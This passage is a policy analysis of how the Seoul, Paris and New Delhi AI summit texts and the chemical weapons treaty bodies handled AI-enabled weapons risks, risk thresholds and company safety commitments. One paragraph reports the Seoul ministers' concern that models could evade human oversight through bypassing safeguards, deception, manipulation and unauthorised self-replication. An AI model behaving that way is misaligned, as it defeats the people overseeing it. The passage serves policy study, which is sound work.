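The last phrase, "means of delivery", adds the equipment that spreads an agent, since a toxin that stays in its container threatens few people. The Security Council defines the term narrowly as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" for the purpose. An ordinary farm drone with a spray tank would probably fall outside that definition. The ministers did not adopt it or any other, so a government could read the phrase to include the drone.

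The statement omits two of the four CBRN categories, radiological and nuclear. All seven G7 governments endorsed it, although they had listed both risks in their code for companies in October 2023. The omission is more striking because Resolution 1540, whose vocabulary closely resembles the ministers', covers nuclear weapons throughout. India and Israel, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, were among the endorsers, and perhaps nobody wanted to reopen that subject. Or the drafters may have thought that a terrorist's main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material, and that a chatbot does little to help with that. Neither guess explains the omission of radiological weapons, which need no chain reaction and no such rare material.

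The ministers also left cyberattack out of the severe risks they named, although it was one of the two fields named at Bletchley and the one with the firmer evidence. Their list is not closed, since they wrote only that these capabilities "could" pose severe risks, and anyone working on thresholds remained free to add others.

### Why the treaties stand beside it

The ministers tied a new concern about AI to existing prohibitions by citing the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540. A government could therefore endorse the sentence without changing its view of which weapons are wrong. The three instruments cover different parts of the problem, and none would have been enough alone.

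The CWC deals with help most directly. Its ban on assistance covers helping "anyone", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, so it applies to helping terrorists as well as states.

The BWC's ban on assistance has a gap. In Article III, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *BTWC Text*, parties promise not to transfer biological weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", but the separate ban on assistance covers help to a "State, group of States or international organizations" and does not mention individuals or terrorist groups. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes the article as banning help to "anyone", which is broader than the treaty's wording. Article IV partly fills the gap by requiring each party to prohibit and prevent the making of such weapons on its own territory.

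The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will writes in its guide *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution's purpose is to close the treaties' gaps on non-state actors. Chatham House explains that the resolution is binding under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose rules on states once it has found a threat to peace. The national laws it requires must also cover people who assist or finance an attempt to get the weapons. Such a law would cover a developer who knowingly helped a terrorist through a chatbot, but probably not one whose model did so without anyone at the company knowing, which is the case that worried the ministers.

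The resolution's duty to control materials might cover AI models, because "related materials" includes technology on national control lists if it could help someone design or make the weapons. If a government put certain AI models on its list, it could argue that the resolution already required it to control their export. The ministers did not take up this possibility, nor did they copy the resolution's follow-up system. In 2004 the Council set up a committee and called on states to report to it within six months. The Seoul ministers "stress the importance of multilateral discussion" but do not name a forum for it.

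### The other severe risk

In paragraph 1.4, the ministers recognise that "such severe risks" could also come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They give the examples of a model bypassing safeguards, using manipulation and deception, and copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

The statement uses the word "propensity" when it discusses loss of human control, but not in its paragraph on weapons. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is dangerous because a person may ask it to help. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, testers also have to find out whether it tends to evade control, which a test of ability cannot show. The ministers also had no treaty to cite on this risk, since no convention forbids a computer program from deceiving its operators.

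The ministers seem to have been less sure about models with advanced agentic capabilities, meaning those that can carry out long tasks on their own, than about weapons. They note the importance of "gathering further empirical data" on these models and make no such request about weapons. They also acknowledge "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of these models, including by working with developers on safeguards. A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The clause on prevention is the most demanding in the safety paragraphs, but the ministers introduced it with "acknowledge", one of the weakest verbs.

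### The threshold promise

In W3 the ministers say what they will do about both dangers. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds at which the level of risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the model capabilities that could pose severe risks. They plan to do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

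*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk threshold by the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold by what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. Aviation already uses risk thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, a risk threshold might be a maximum yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a person with no laboratory training through some step in making a pathogen. Risk thresholds are closer to what governments care about, but nobody knows how to calculate the risk reliably, while testers can at least try to measure capabilities.

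Because W3 includes the words "absent appropriate mitigations", a company could still release a model above the threshold as long as the model had adequate safeguards.

The ministers could keep this promise without any result. They planned only to collaborate, with the "ambition" of producing proposals, and did not name who would consider them. The clause is still more exact than anything in the Bletchley Declaration except the promise to meet again, because outsiders can check whether a proposal appeared by February 2025.

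In W2, by comparison, the ministers "resolve to work together to advance" scientific reports on AI risk. They also look forward to the final version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which was then in draft and had the same deadline, the French summit.

### How the promise grew in the retelling

On the day of the announcement, most readers saw a stronger version of the statement. The UK government's press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In W3, the ministers did not use the word "shared", and they hoped to develop proposals, not thresholds. The release also replaced the weak verb on human oversight with a strong one, saying that countries had "committed to working with companies to implement appropriate safeguards". Landi went further, writing that the countries would develop "an internationally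 recognised threshold".

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, distinguished between thresholds for companies and thresholds for countries, which others did not. She said companies were to establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". However, she used "set" instead of "identify", which makes it sound as though countries would decide where the thresholds lie.

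The Computer Weekly headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, changed the meaning as well as the strength. Schuett and colleagues use "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, whereas the ministers' threshold marks the point where safeguards become necessary. But Schuett and colleagues also note that the term has no universally accepted definition, and the magazine's summary below the headline included the words "without safeguards in place", so the headline was loosely worded more than false.

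The phrase may have come from Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. She was speaking about the promises the companies had made the day before. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, she calls for agreement on the "red lines" where AI development would become too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Computer Weekly left out "without adequate mitigation" when it quoted her.

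The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that works on AI policy, also used the stronger version at first. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* listed the 27 countries together with the companies as having "committed to setting risk thresholds". By February 2025, its *Thresholds for Frontier AI* described "the ambition to identify thresholds", which is almost exactly what the ministers wrote.

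### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, before the ministers issued their statement. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral AI from France; Samsung and Naver from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. Officials had added more names to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by 7 February 2025.

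The text, of which the policy archive AGORA keeps a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary. Each company undertakes to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the French summit. Eight numbered commitments follow, and under them the companies will:

- I. assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
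- II. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and watch how close a model comes to them
- III. explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds
- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all"
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this
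- VI. give staff the roles, responsibilities and resources to carry it out
- VII. tell the public how they are doing, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit
- VIII. explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework.

The companies' commitments are much firmer than the ministers' paragraphs. Their main verb is "will", they result in a public document, and commitment IV includes an action that would cost a company money. The companies also accept that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", a standard the ministers did not set for their own thresholds.

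The text does not name any weapon, so each company decides which severe risks its framework covers. It does say that thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that bind the company's home government, and the CWC and BWC would be obvious candidates. A company can satisfy commitment VIII by explaining that no outsider is involved. It can also change its framework later, because approaches "may evolve", provided it publishes the change and its reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report, welcomed the promises in the British press release but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

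The timing was also awkward because companies and governments had the same target date, the French summit. Companies were supposed to define their thresholds with input from their home governments, "as appropriate", and publish by then. But a company that kept to the schedule had no government threshold to build on, so companies were likely to define the dangerous level first.

### Nine months of work

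Between May 2024 and February 2025, governments and others mostly asked questions. The OECD opened its public consultation on 26 July and drew 45 participants. In September and October it surveyed 379 experts on 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 replied. Schuett and colleagues scored the answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) and strongly opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone (−1.43). They also opposed leaving them to governments alone, though less strongly (−0.42).

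Respondents did not agree on how to set a threshold. Nearly a third had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numerical. Respondents from business were much less supportive than the rest (0.5 against 1.33) of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because nobody was asked directly whether they are the right tool. When the OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed the early results on 14 November, some members raised the same doubt. A threshold suits cases where risk rises sharply past some value, as with speed limits, but according to OECD (2025), participants thought it might not suit others.

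A week later about a hundred people met near San Francisco, at a conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute organised with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The new network of national institutes had just held its first meeting in San Francisco, with risk assessment for advanced systems on the programme (Jackson 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*). The conference came closest to the collaboration that W3 describes, with company staff and researchers both present and thresholds on the agenda. But in the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, officials presented it as a way to put the companies' commitments into practice. In its invitation, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the institute asked for papers on "Who should set thresholds and why?", a question that was still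 open half a year after Seoul.

In *AI risk thresholds*, published before the French summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged governments to "jointly take first steps" towards international thresholds. It suggested they begin by agreeing that thresholds were needed. It argued against delay, saying that imperfect interim thresholds based on expert judgement would protect the public better than waiting for certainty, and that radiation and food safety regulators already work this way.

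On 7 February 2025, three days before the main summit opened in Paris, the OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session outside the city on thresholds. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The organisers listed the unsettled questions in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what should happen when a model crosses one. They invited further research. The 27 governments presented no joint proposal at the session or the summit, and the summit's declaration set no thresholds. In August, six months after the target date, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

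The ministers may have met the literal terms of their plan, since collaboration did take place, but they fell short of its ambition. Officials may have exchanged a draft in private, but the organisers' list of open questions makes it unlikely that they agreed on one.

The difficulty of the science only partly excuses the lack of agreed thresholds. By the time of the Paris session, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all published their own, and the EU and the United States had written thresholds into their rules based on the computing power used to train a model. Those thresholds determine which models get extra scrutiny. They don't define when a risk is severe, but they show that officials could agree on an imperfect threshold. Agreement among 27 governments is harder, and nobody was responsible for securing it. W3 names no lead country, working group or meeting. French officials had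 also told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at their summit.

The scientific report in W2 came out in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It had a chair, a writing team and a published draft before the ministers mentioned it, and it could record disagreements instead of resolving them. These conditions probably mattered more than the difference between "resolve" and "plan".

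### The five questions

1. **Who endorsed it?** Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, on 22 May 2024. China attended and did not endorse.
2. **Which weapons are named?** Chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, in the hands of non-state actors. Nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattack and states' own programmes are absent.
3. **What is promised?** A plan to identify severe-risk thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, shared testing work between institutes, and support for scientific reports. The danger from weapons itself is only recognised.
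4. **By when?** Before the French summit of February 2025. The scientific report met that date, and the threshold proposals did not appear.
5. **Who checks?** Nobody. The ministers gave no body the job of producing the proposals or of reporting that they were late.

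## The Paris and New Delhi summit declarations

The Paris statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 drew many more endorsers than the earlier summit texts, but they no longer mention chemical, biological or any other weapons. No government announced that it was dropping the subject. Neither text contains the words "severe risks" or "threshold", although the Seoul ministers had hoped to have threshold proposals ready for Paris.

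### The Paris statement

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, officials sent EU governments the text for adoption, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The statement's six priorities are wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, sustainability, and coordinated international governance.

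Paragraph 5 comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul. The endorsers write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend the role" of the two earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They call only one danger a risk anywhere in the text: "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity." Disinformation had come second to cybersecurity and biotechnology at Bletchley, but it was the only one of the three left in the Paris text.

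A footnote limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only", which excludes military AI. That limit doesn't explain why the statement leaves out terrorists. According to the same footnote, earlier summits took the same approach. The ministers in Seoul still named chemical and biological weapons.

### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published in full, has seven pillars, or "chakras", each with at least one voluntary initiative.

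| Pillar | Initiative | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources | take note |
| Economic growth and social good | the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI | take note |
| Trustworthy AI | the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note | recognise its development |
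| Science | a network of research institutions that use AI | take note |
| Social empowerment | a platform for exchanging knowledge about AI adoption | take note of its development |
| Human capital | principles for retraining workers, and a playbook on workforce development | take note |
| Energy efficiency | principles for resilient and efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | recognise the principles, take note of the playbook |

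Every verb in the last column belongs on the lowest step of the ladder. In diplomacy, "take note" usually signals neither approval nor disapproval, so a government could endorse the Declaration without supporting any of the initiatives.

The closest wording to a weapons clause is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the endorsers write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and, in the same sentence, recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They don't explain what they mean by "potential security aspects", which could cover a stolen model or a hacked hospital as well as a biological attack. The Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safe" or "safety", or any reference to Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

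The New Delhi declaration's sentence on security was already in a draft that EU governments had nine days before the leaders met, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), so it did not result from last-minute bargaining. Later changes mostly corrected grammar and spelling. Officials had labelled the draft "revised", so an earlier version may have contained more on security.

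### Why weapons dropped out

The names of the summits changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a matching shift in focus from existential risk at Bletchley to real-world effects in New Delhi. The agenda had begun to broaden before Paris, at the Seoul summit, which dropped "safety" from its title. The ministers' statement from Seoul had more paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity than on safety, but it still named chemical and biological weapons, so a wider agenda did not by itself exclude weapons.

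The French plan for five topics dates from around the time of the Seoul summit. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists them as AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. A clause on terrorists and nerve agents would have had to fit under "trust in AI", along with all other concerns about the technology's trustworthiness.

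The change of US administration came too late to explain this choice of topics, since EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the Paris texts on 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Donald Trump took office. But the change does help explain why nobody restored the weapons clause. Joe Biden's government had endorsed both earlier texts and would have been a natural defender of the Seoul wording. Three weeks into the new administration, Vance (2025), the US vice-president, told the Paris summit in *Remarks* that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

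India had its own reasons to move further from risk. It wanted "AI for All", which New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, explained as equity, access and global cooperation. Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people, while India admitted 300,000, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the event. India was also seeking investment, which gave it little reason to lead with mass-casualty attacks. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) described the summit as being as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, with AI executives announcing deals all week.

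Hosts could leave weapons off the agenda this quietly because each one starts with a new draft. No rule obliged the French or Indian drafters to carry over a sentence from Seoul, whereas a treaty clause stays in force until the parties change it. Nobody had to argue that the danger had passed, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio even came to New Delhi to present a new edition of the international scientific report on AI safety, which discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to Brookings.

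### Two refusals in Paris

The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments that endorsed the Paris statement, including China's, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain did not endorse it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, says that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused.

Britain gave its reasons several times. In a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, Vallance (2025) said that the government agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". In another ministerial answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Clark (2025) added that Britain had worked for wording that balanced opportunity with security but could not get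 agreement on all parts. In July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords.

The complaint fits the text, which contains nothing on national security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, still found it "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. British ministers have not published the wording they wanted, so it is impossible to tell whether it resembled Seoul's paragraph on weapons.

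The Law Gazette reported that the US government declined to give its reasons, so Vance's speech is the closest thing to an official explanation. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions reports that American officials disliked references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". RUSI, too, treats this as speculation, though widespread. If it is right, the United States thought the statement contained too much on subjects other than security, while Britain wanted more on security.

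### What had changed a year later

Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The US administration was the same one that had refused in Paris, and its views had not softened. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the head of the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026). He condemned "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintained an atmosphere of fear.

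But the text had changed a great deal since Paris. The Paris endorsers had written about sustainability, gender equality, human rights law and market concentration, and had reaffirmed their commitment to start that same UN dialogue. None of this is in the New Delhi Declaration. Its endorsers promise to respect national sovereignty, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times, compared with once in the Paris text. Kratsios did not explain why the United States endorsed the declaration, but it contained almost nothing for him to object to. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

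The United States also had a diplomatic reason to please India, the host. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, took this as a sign of much warmer relations after a quarrel over Russian oil.

Britain's decision to endorse the New Delhi Declaration is harder to reconcile with its reasons for rejecting the Paris statement. It had found the Paris statement too vague on governance and too thin on national security, and the New Delhi Declaration was weaker on both. *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), a UK government press release from before the summit, listed growth, jobs and public services as the government's aims. No minister appears to have explained publicly why the earlier objection no longer applied. Perhaps British officials had stopped expecting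 these texts to deal with security. They may also have noticed that the other six G7 members were all endorsing the declaration, so refusing would have made Britain the only exception.

### Who endorsed in New Delhi

When India released the Declaration on 21 February 2026, it had 88 endorsers, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it dates from between those two counts. The two organisations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor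 countries.

The list includes the United States as well as Iran and Cuba, and Ukraine as well as Russia. China is also listed, although Perrigo found the country "all but absent" from the summit, which took place in the week of the Chinese New Year.

### What the companies promised this time

On 19 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, the Canadian developer Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

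Companies make two voluntary commitments. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is to help build tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that participants keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods.

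Seven of these companies had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. The New Delhi commitments do not cancel that promise, but Perrigo found that they do not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. Language testing could help somewhat with safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Bengali, but the Indian ministry presented it as a way to make AI more effective and more widely available.

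Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long called for regulation of advanced AI, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said delegates had discussed dangers from national security to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but none of this had reached the official outcome.

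### Did breadth cost content?

Across the four summits, it looks as though governments traded content for numbers.

| Summit | Endorsers | Nearest wording to a weapons clause |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "chemical or biological weapons" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | "Trust and Safety" |
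| New Delhi, count of 24 February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | "potential security aspects" |

The New Delhi declaration dropped most of the contentious wording in the Paris text, and two governments that had refused the Paris text endorsed the New Delhi one. This is the best evidence of a trade between contentious wording and wider support. China's record is also consistent with such a trade. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but not the Seoul text, the only one of the four that names weapons, though it may have had other reasons in Seoul.

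But the number of endorsers alone cannot explain why weapons disappeared from the declarations. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the wording became much more specific while the number of endorsers hardly changed. Of the 27 countries that endorsed the Seoul statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Most of the newcomers would not have objected to a ban on chemical weapons either. Of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, only Egypt and Israel are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel had accepted the Seoul wording. Resolution 1540 also already binds all 87 to keep such weapons from terrorists.

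The governments in New Delhi would have disagreed about the other half of the Seoul sentence, the idea that AI models themselves create a danger, because it invites controls on models. Brookings reports that much of the world fears that economic and regulatory barriers will exclude it from AI, and the US government was hostile to talk of "speculative risks". A weapons clause might therefore have led some governments not to endorse the declaration, but there is no sign that India tried to include one and had to give it up. More likely, India chose a subject that most governments wanted to discuss, and both the long list of endorsers and the missing clause followed from that.

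Supporters of the broad approach can point out that AI affects everyone, while 28 governments chosen by Britain had no mandate to set the world's priorities. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *India AI Impact Summit Day 5*, from the British trade body techUK, praised it for putting those countries' needs at the centre, which earlier summits had not done. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have used it, and that it made welfare and human flourishing respectable subjects. A government that has endorsed an undemanding declaration may also find it easier to endorse a more demanding one later. Work on severe risks can continue elsewhere, as it did in the network of national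 safety institutes.

This case is weaker because the Declaration does little for poorer states either. Its endorsers recognise that affordable AI is important, but they pledge no money, chips or computing time. Nolan points out that they sidestepped the concentration of computing power, of which the United States and China control roughly 90%. The endorsers in New Delhi also made no demands of anyone, and legitimacy matters most when a group is about to make one.

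Wide endorsement also adds little control over the most capable models. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that companies build them almost entirely in the United States, with a few in China, so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world". This is less true for weapons, because an attacker could use an American chatbot in any country and buy the materials in another, and the governments of those countries would have to stop it. A broad statement on that subject would have been useful, and some 90 governments and organisations had just shown they would endorse a common text. France launched a separate text in November 2026, before the next summit in the series, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027.

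### The five questions

1. **Who endorsed them?** In Paris, 60 national governments, the EU and the African Union, without the United States or Britain. In New Delhi, 89 countries and two international organisations by 24 February 2026, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.
2. **Which weapons do they name?** None. The Paris endorsers name risks to information integrity, and the New Delhi endorsers refer only to "potential security aspects". The Paris text excludes military AI in a footnote.
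3. **What do they promise?** In Paris, continued work on information integrity and transparency, and a UN dialogue on governance. In New Delhi, work towards "shared understanding" and continued cooperation, with voluntary initiatives that the endorsers mostly just note.
4. **By when?** Neither text has a deadline. The Paris endorsers list several events in 2025 at which they hope to follow up.
5. **Who checks?** Nobody, in either case.

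## Statements made under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

Governments have also discussed AI at meetings of the parties to the CWC and the BWC, where, unlike at a summit, they are already bound by a treaty. The CWC's parties pay for a permanent organisation, the OPCW, with about 500 staff, its own laboratory and teams of inspectors. The BWC's parties share a support unit of about four people in Geneva. Both treaties ban an entire class of weapon, so comparing what their members have done about AI gives a rough idea of how much the institutions matter.

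### What a treaty body can do

A case from early 2026 illustrates what the CWC's parties can do when a new poison appears, though it did not involve AI. On 14 February, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The council's 41 member states oversee the organisation between annual conferences.

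On 5 March the five governments used a clause in the treaty to request clarification from Russia. The Council's chair forwarded the request the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). A nerve agent designed by an AI model would fall under the same definition, and governments could request clarification about it in the same way. The ministers in Seoul created neither an office with authority to interpret their text nor a procedure for complaints.

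OPCW staff also gather evidence on site. Between March 2025 and March 2026, they visited 20 locations in Syria connected with the former government's chemical weapons programme and collected 19 samples. But member states control what the staff may investigate. When Arias described reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, he told the Council that his secretariat "has no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations.

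The BWC, by contrast, has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but the treaty does not require these reports and only a little over half the parties send them. In the Foreign Policy Journal, Prior (2026) attributes the lack of an inspectorate to governments' fear that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies.

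### How AI reached The Hague

The OPCW's experts were discussing AI before there were summits on it. The Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the director-general, recommended in 2018 that the organisation keep assessing AI and related fields. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after Urbina and his colleagues published their experiment with toxic molecules.

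The work sped up in 2024. Arias met ten outside AI experts in April and told the Executive Council in July that he would set up a temporary working group. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC, with 190 participants representing 46 member states. OPCW (2025) reported that the conference stressed AI's risks as well as the need to make its benefits available to all regions and to help developing countries carry out the treaty.

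The working group had fifteen members from fourteen countries, drawn from the advisory board, universities and the chemical and technology industries. Its mandate ran for 2025. The European Union and the United States funded its work, and China hosted one of its three meetings, in Shanghai. The technical setting seems to have made cooperation easier, since China had not endorsed the Seoul statement on AI and chemical weapons a year earlier.

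The treaty lets the director-general create such a group in consultation with members of the advisory board, so Arias did not need a vote by member states. As a result, the group could start quickly, and no government had to take a public position on what the group should find.

### Sixteen recommendations

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group's final report, contains sixteen recommendations under five headings.

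| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | regular assessments of AI; a close watch on automated laboratories |
| Outreach and engagement | 4 | a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis; signs that someone may be misusing AI |
| Verification | 3 | AI to process states' declarations and help identify chemicals |
| Readiness and training | 5 | AI specialists on the staff; simulated inspections; a secure chatbot |
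| Capacity building | 2 | training for member states; partnerships between countries with more and less advanced AI |

Most of the recommendations concern how the OPCW itself could use AI. For example, its members must declare certain chemicals and facilities, and the group wants software to translate these declarations, extract the data and flag inconsistencies, with a person reviewing the results.

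Its recommendations on misuse are more specific than the summit texts. The group asks the secretariat to keep a list of companies that offer retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a desired molecule to a way of making it. It singles out tools that the public can use without an identity check, and suggests that the OPCW warn their suppliers about the risks. A separate list of warning signs would help national authorities recognise misuse. The signs could include unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms, anonymous access for sensitive questions, and attempts to obtain toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

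Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected to the 2022 experiment on the grounds that what works on paper often fails in the laboratory. Much of the difficulty lies in practical skill that people learn through laboratory work. A customer may need less of that skill if software plans a synthesis and a machine carries it out. The group found that such automated laboratories still mostly belong to advanced research centres, but expected them to spread. It warned that remote access could also change the signs inspectors use to recognise suspicious activity.

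One recommendation is close to what Urbina's team did. The experts want the secretariat to consider using AI to explore molecules related to known chemical weapons and to look for new ways of making those weapons from uncontrolled ingredients. This would help inspectors prepare for threats missing from the treaty's lists. The results would also help an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard them.

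In its sixteen recommendations, the group does not ask governments to test AI models or restrict their release. Only the last recommendation is addressed to member states, and it concerns partnerships for sharing expertise. This was partly because of the group's role. Its presentation to states, the OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leaves political considerations to the director-general and the member states.

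In March 2026 Arias told the Council that the report was on the OPCW's website, but that the advisory board still had to formally adopt it before he could endorse it. Member states appointed Sabrina Dallafior Matter to succeed him for a term starting on 25 July 2026, and she inherited much of the responsibility for putting the report into practice.

### What the member states said

In November 2025, 157 states took part in the CWC's annual conference, where "Emerging technologies" was a separate agenda item. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the secretariat circulated two notes on its AI work, and thirteen countries and the EU made statements. The report records no decision or instructions to the secretariat under that item.

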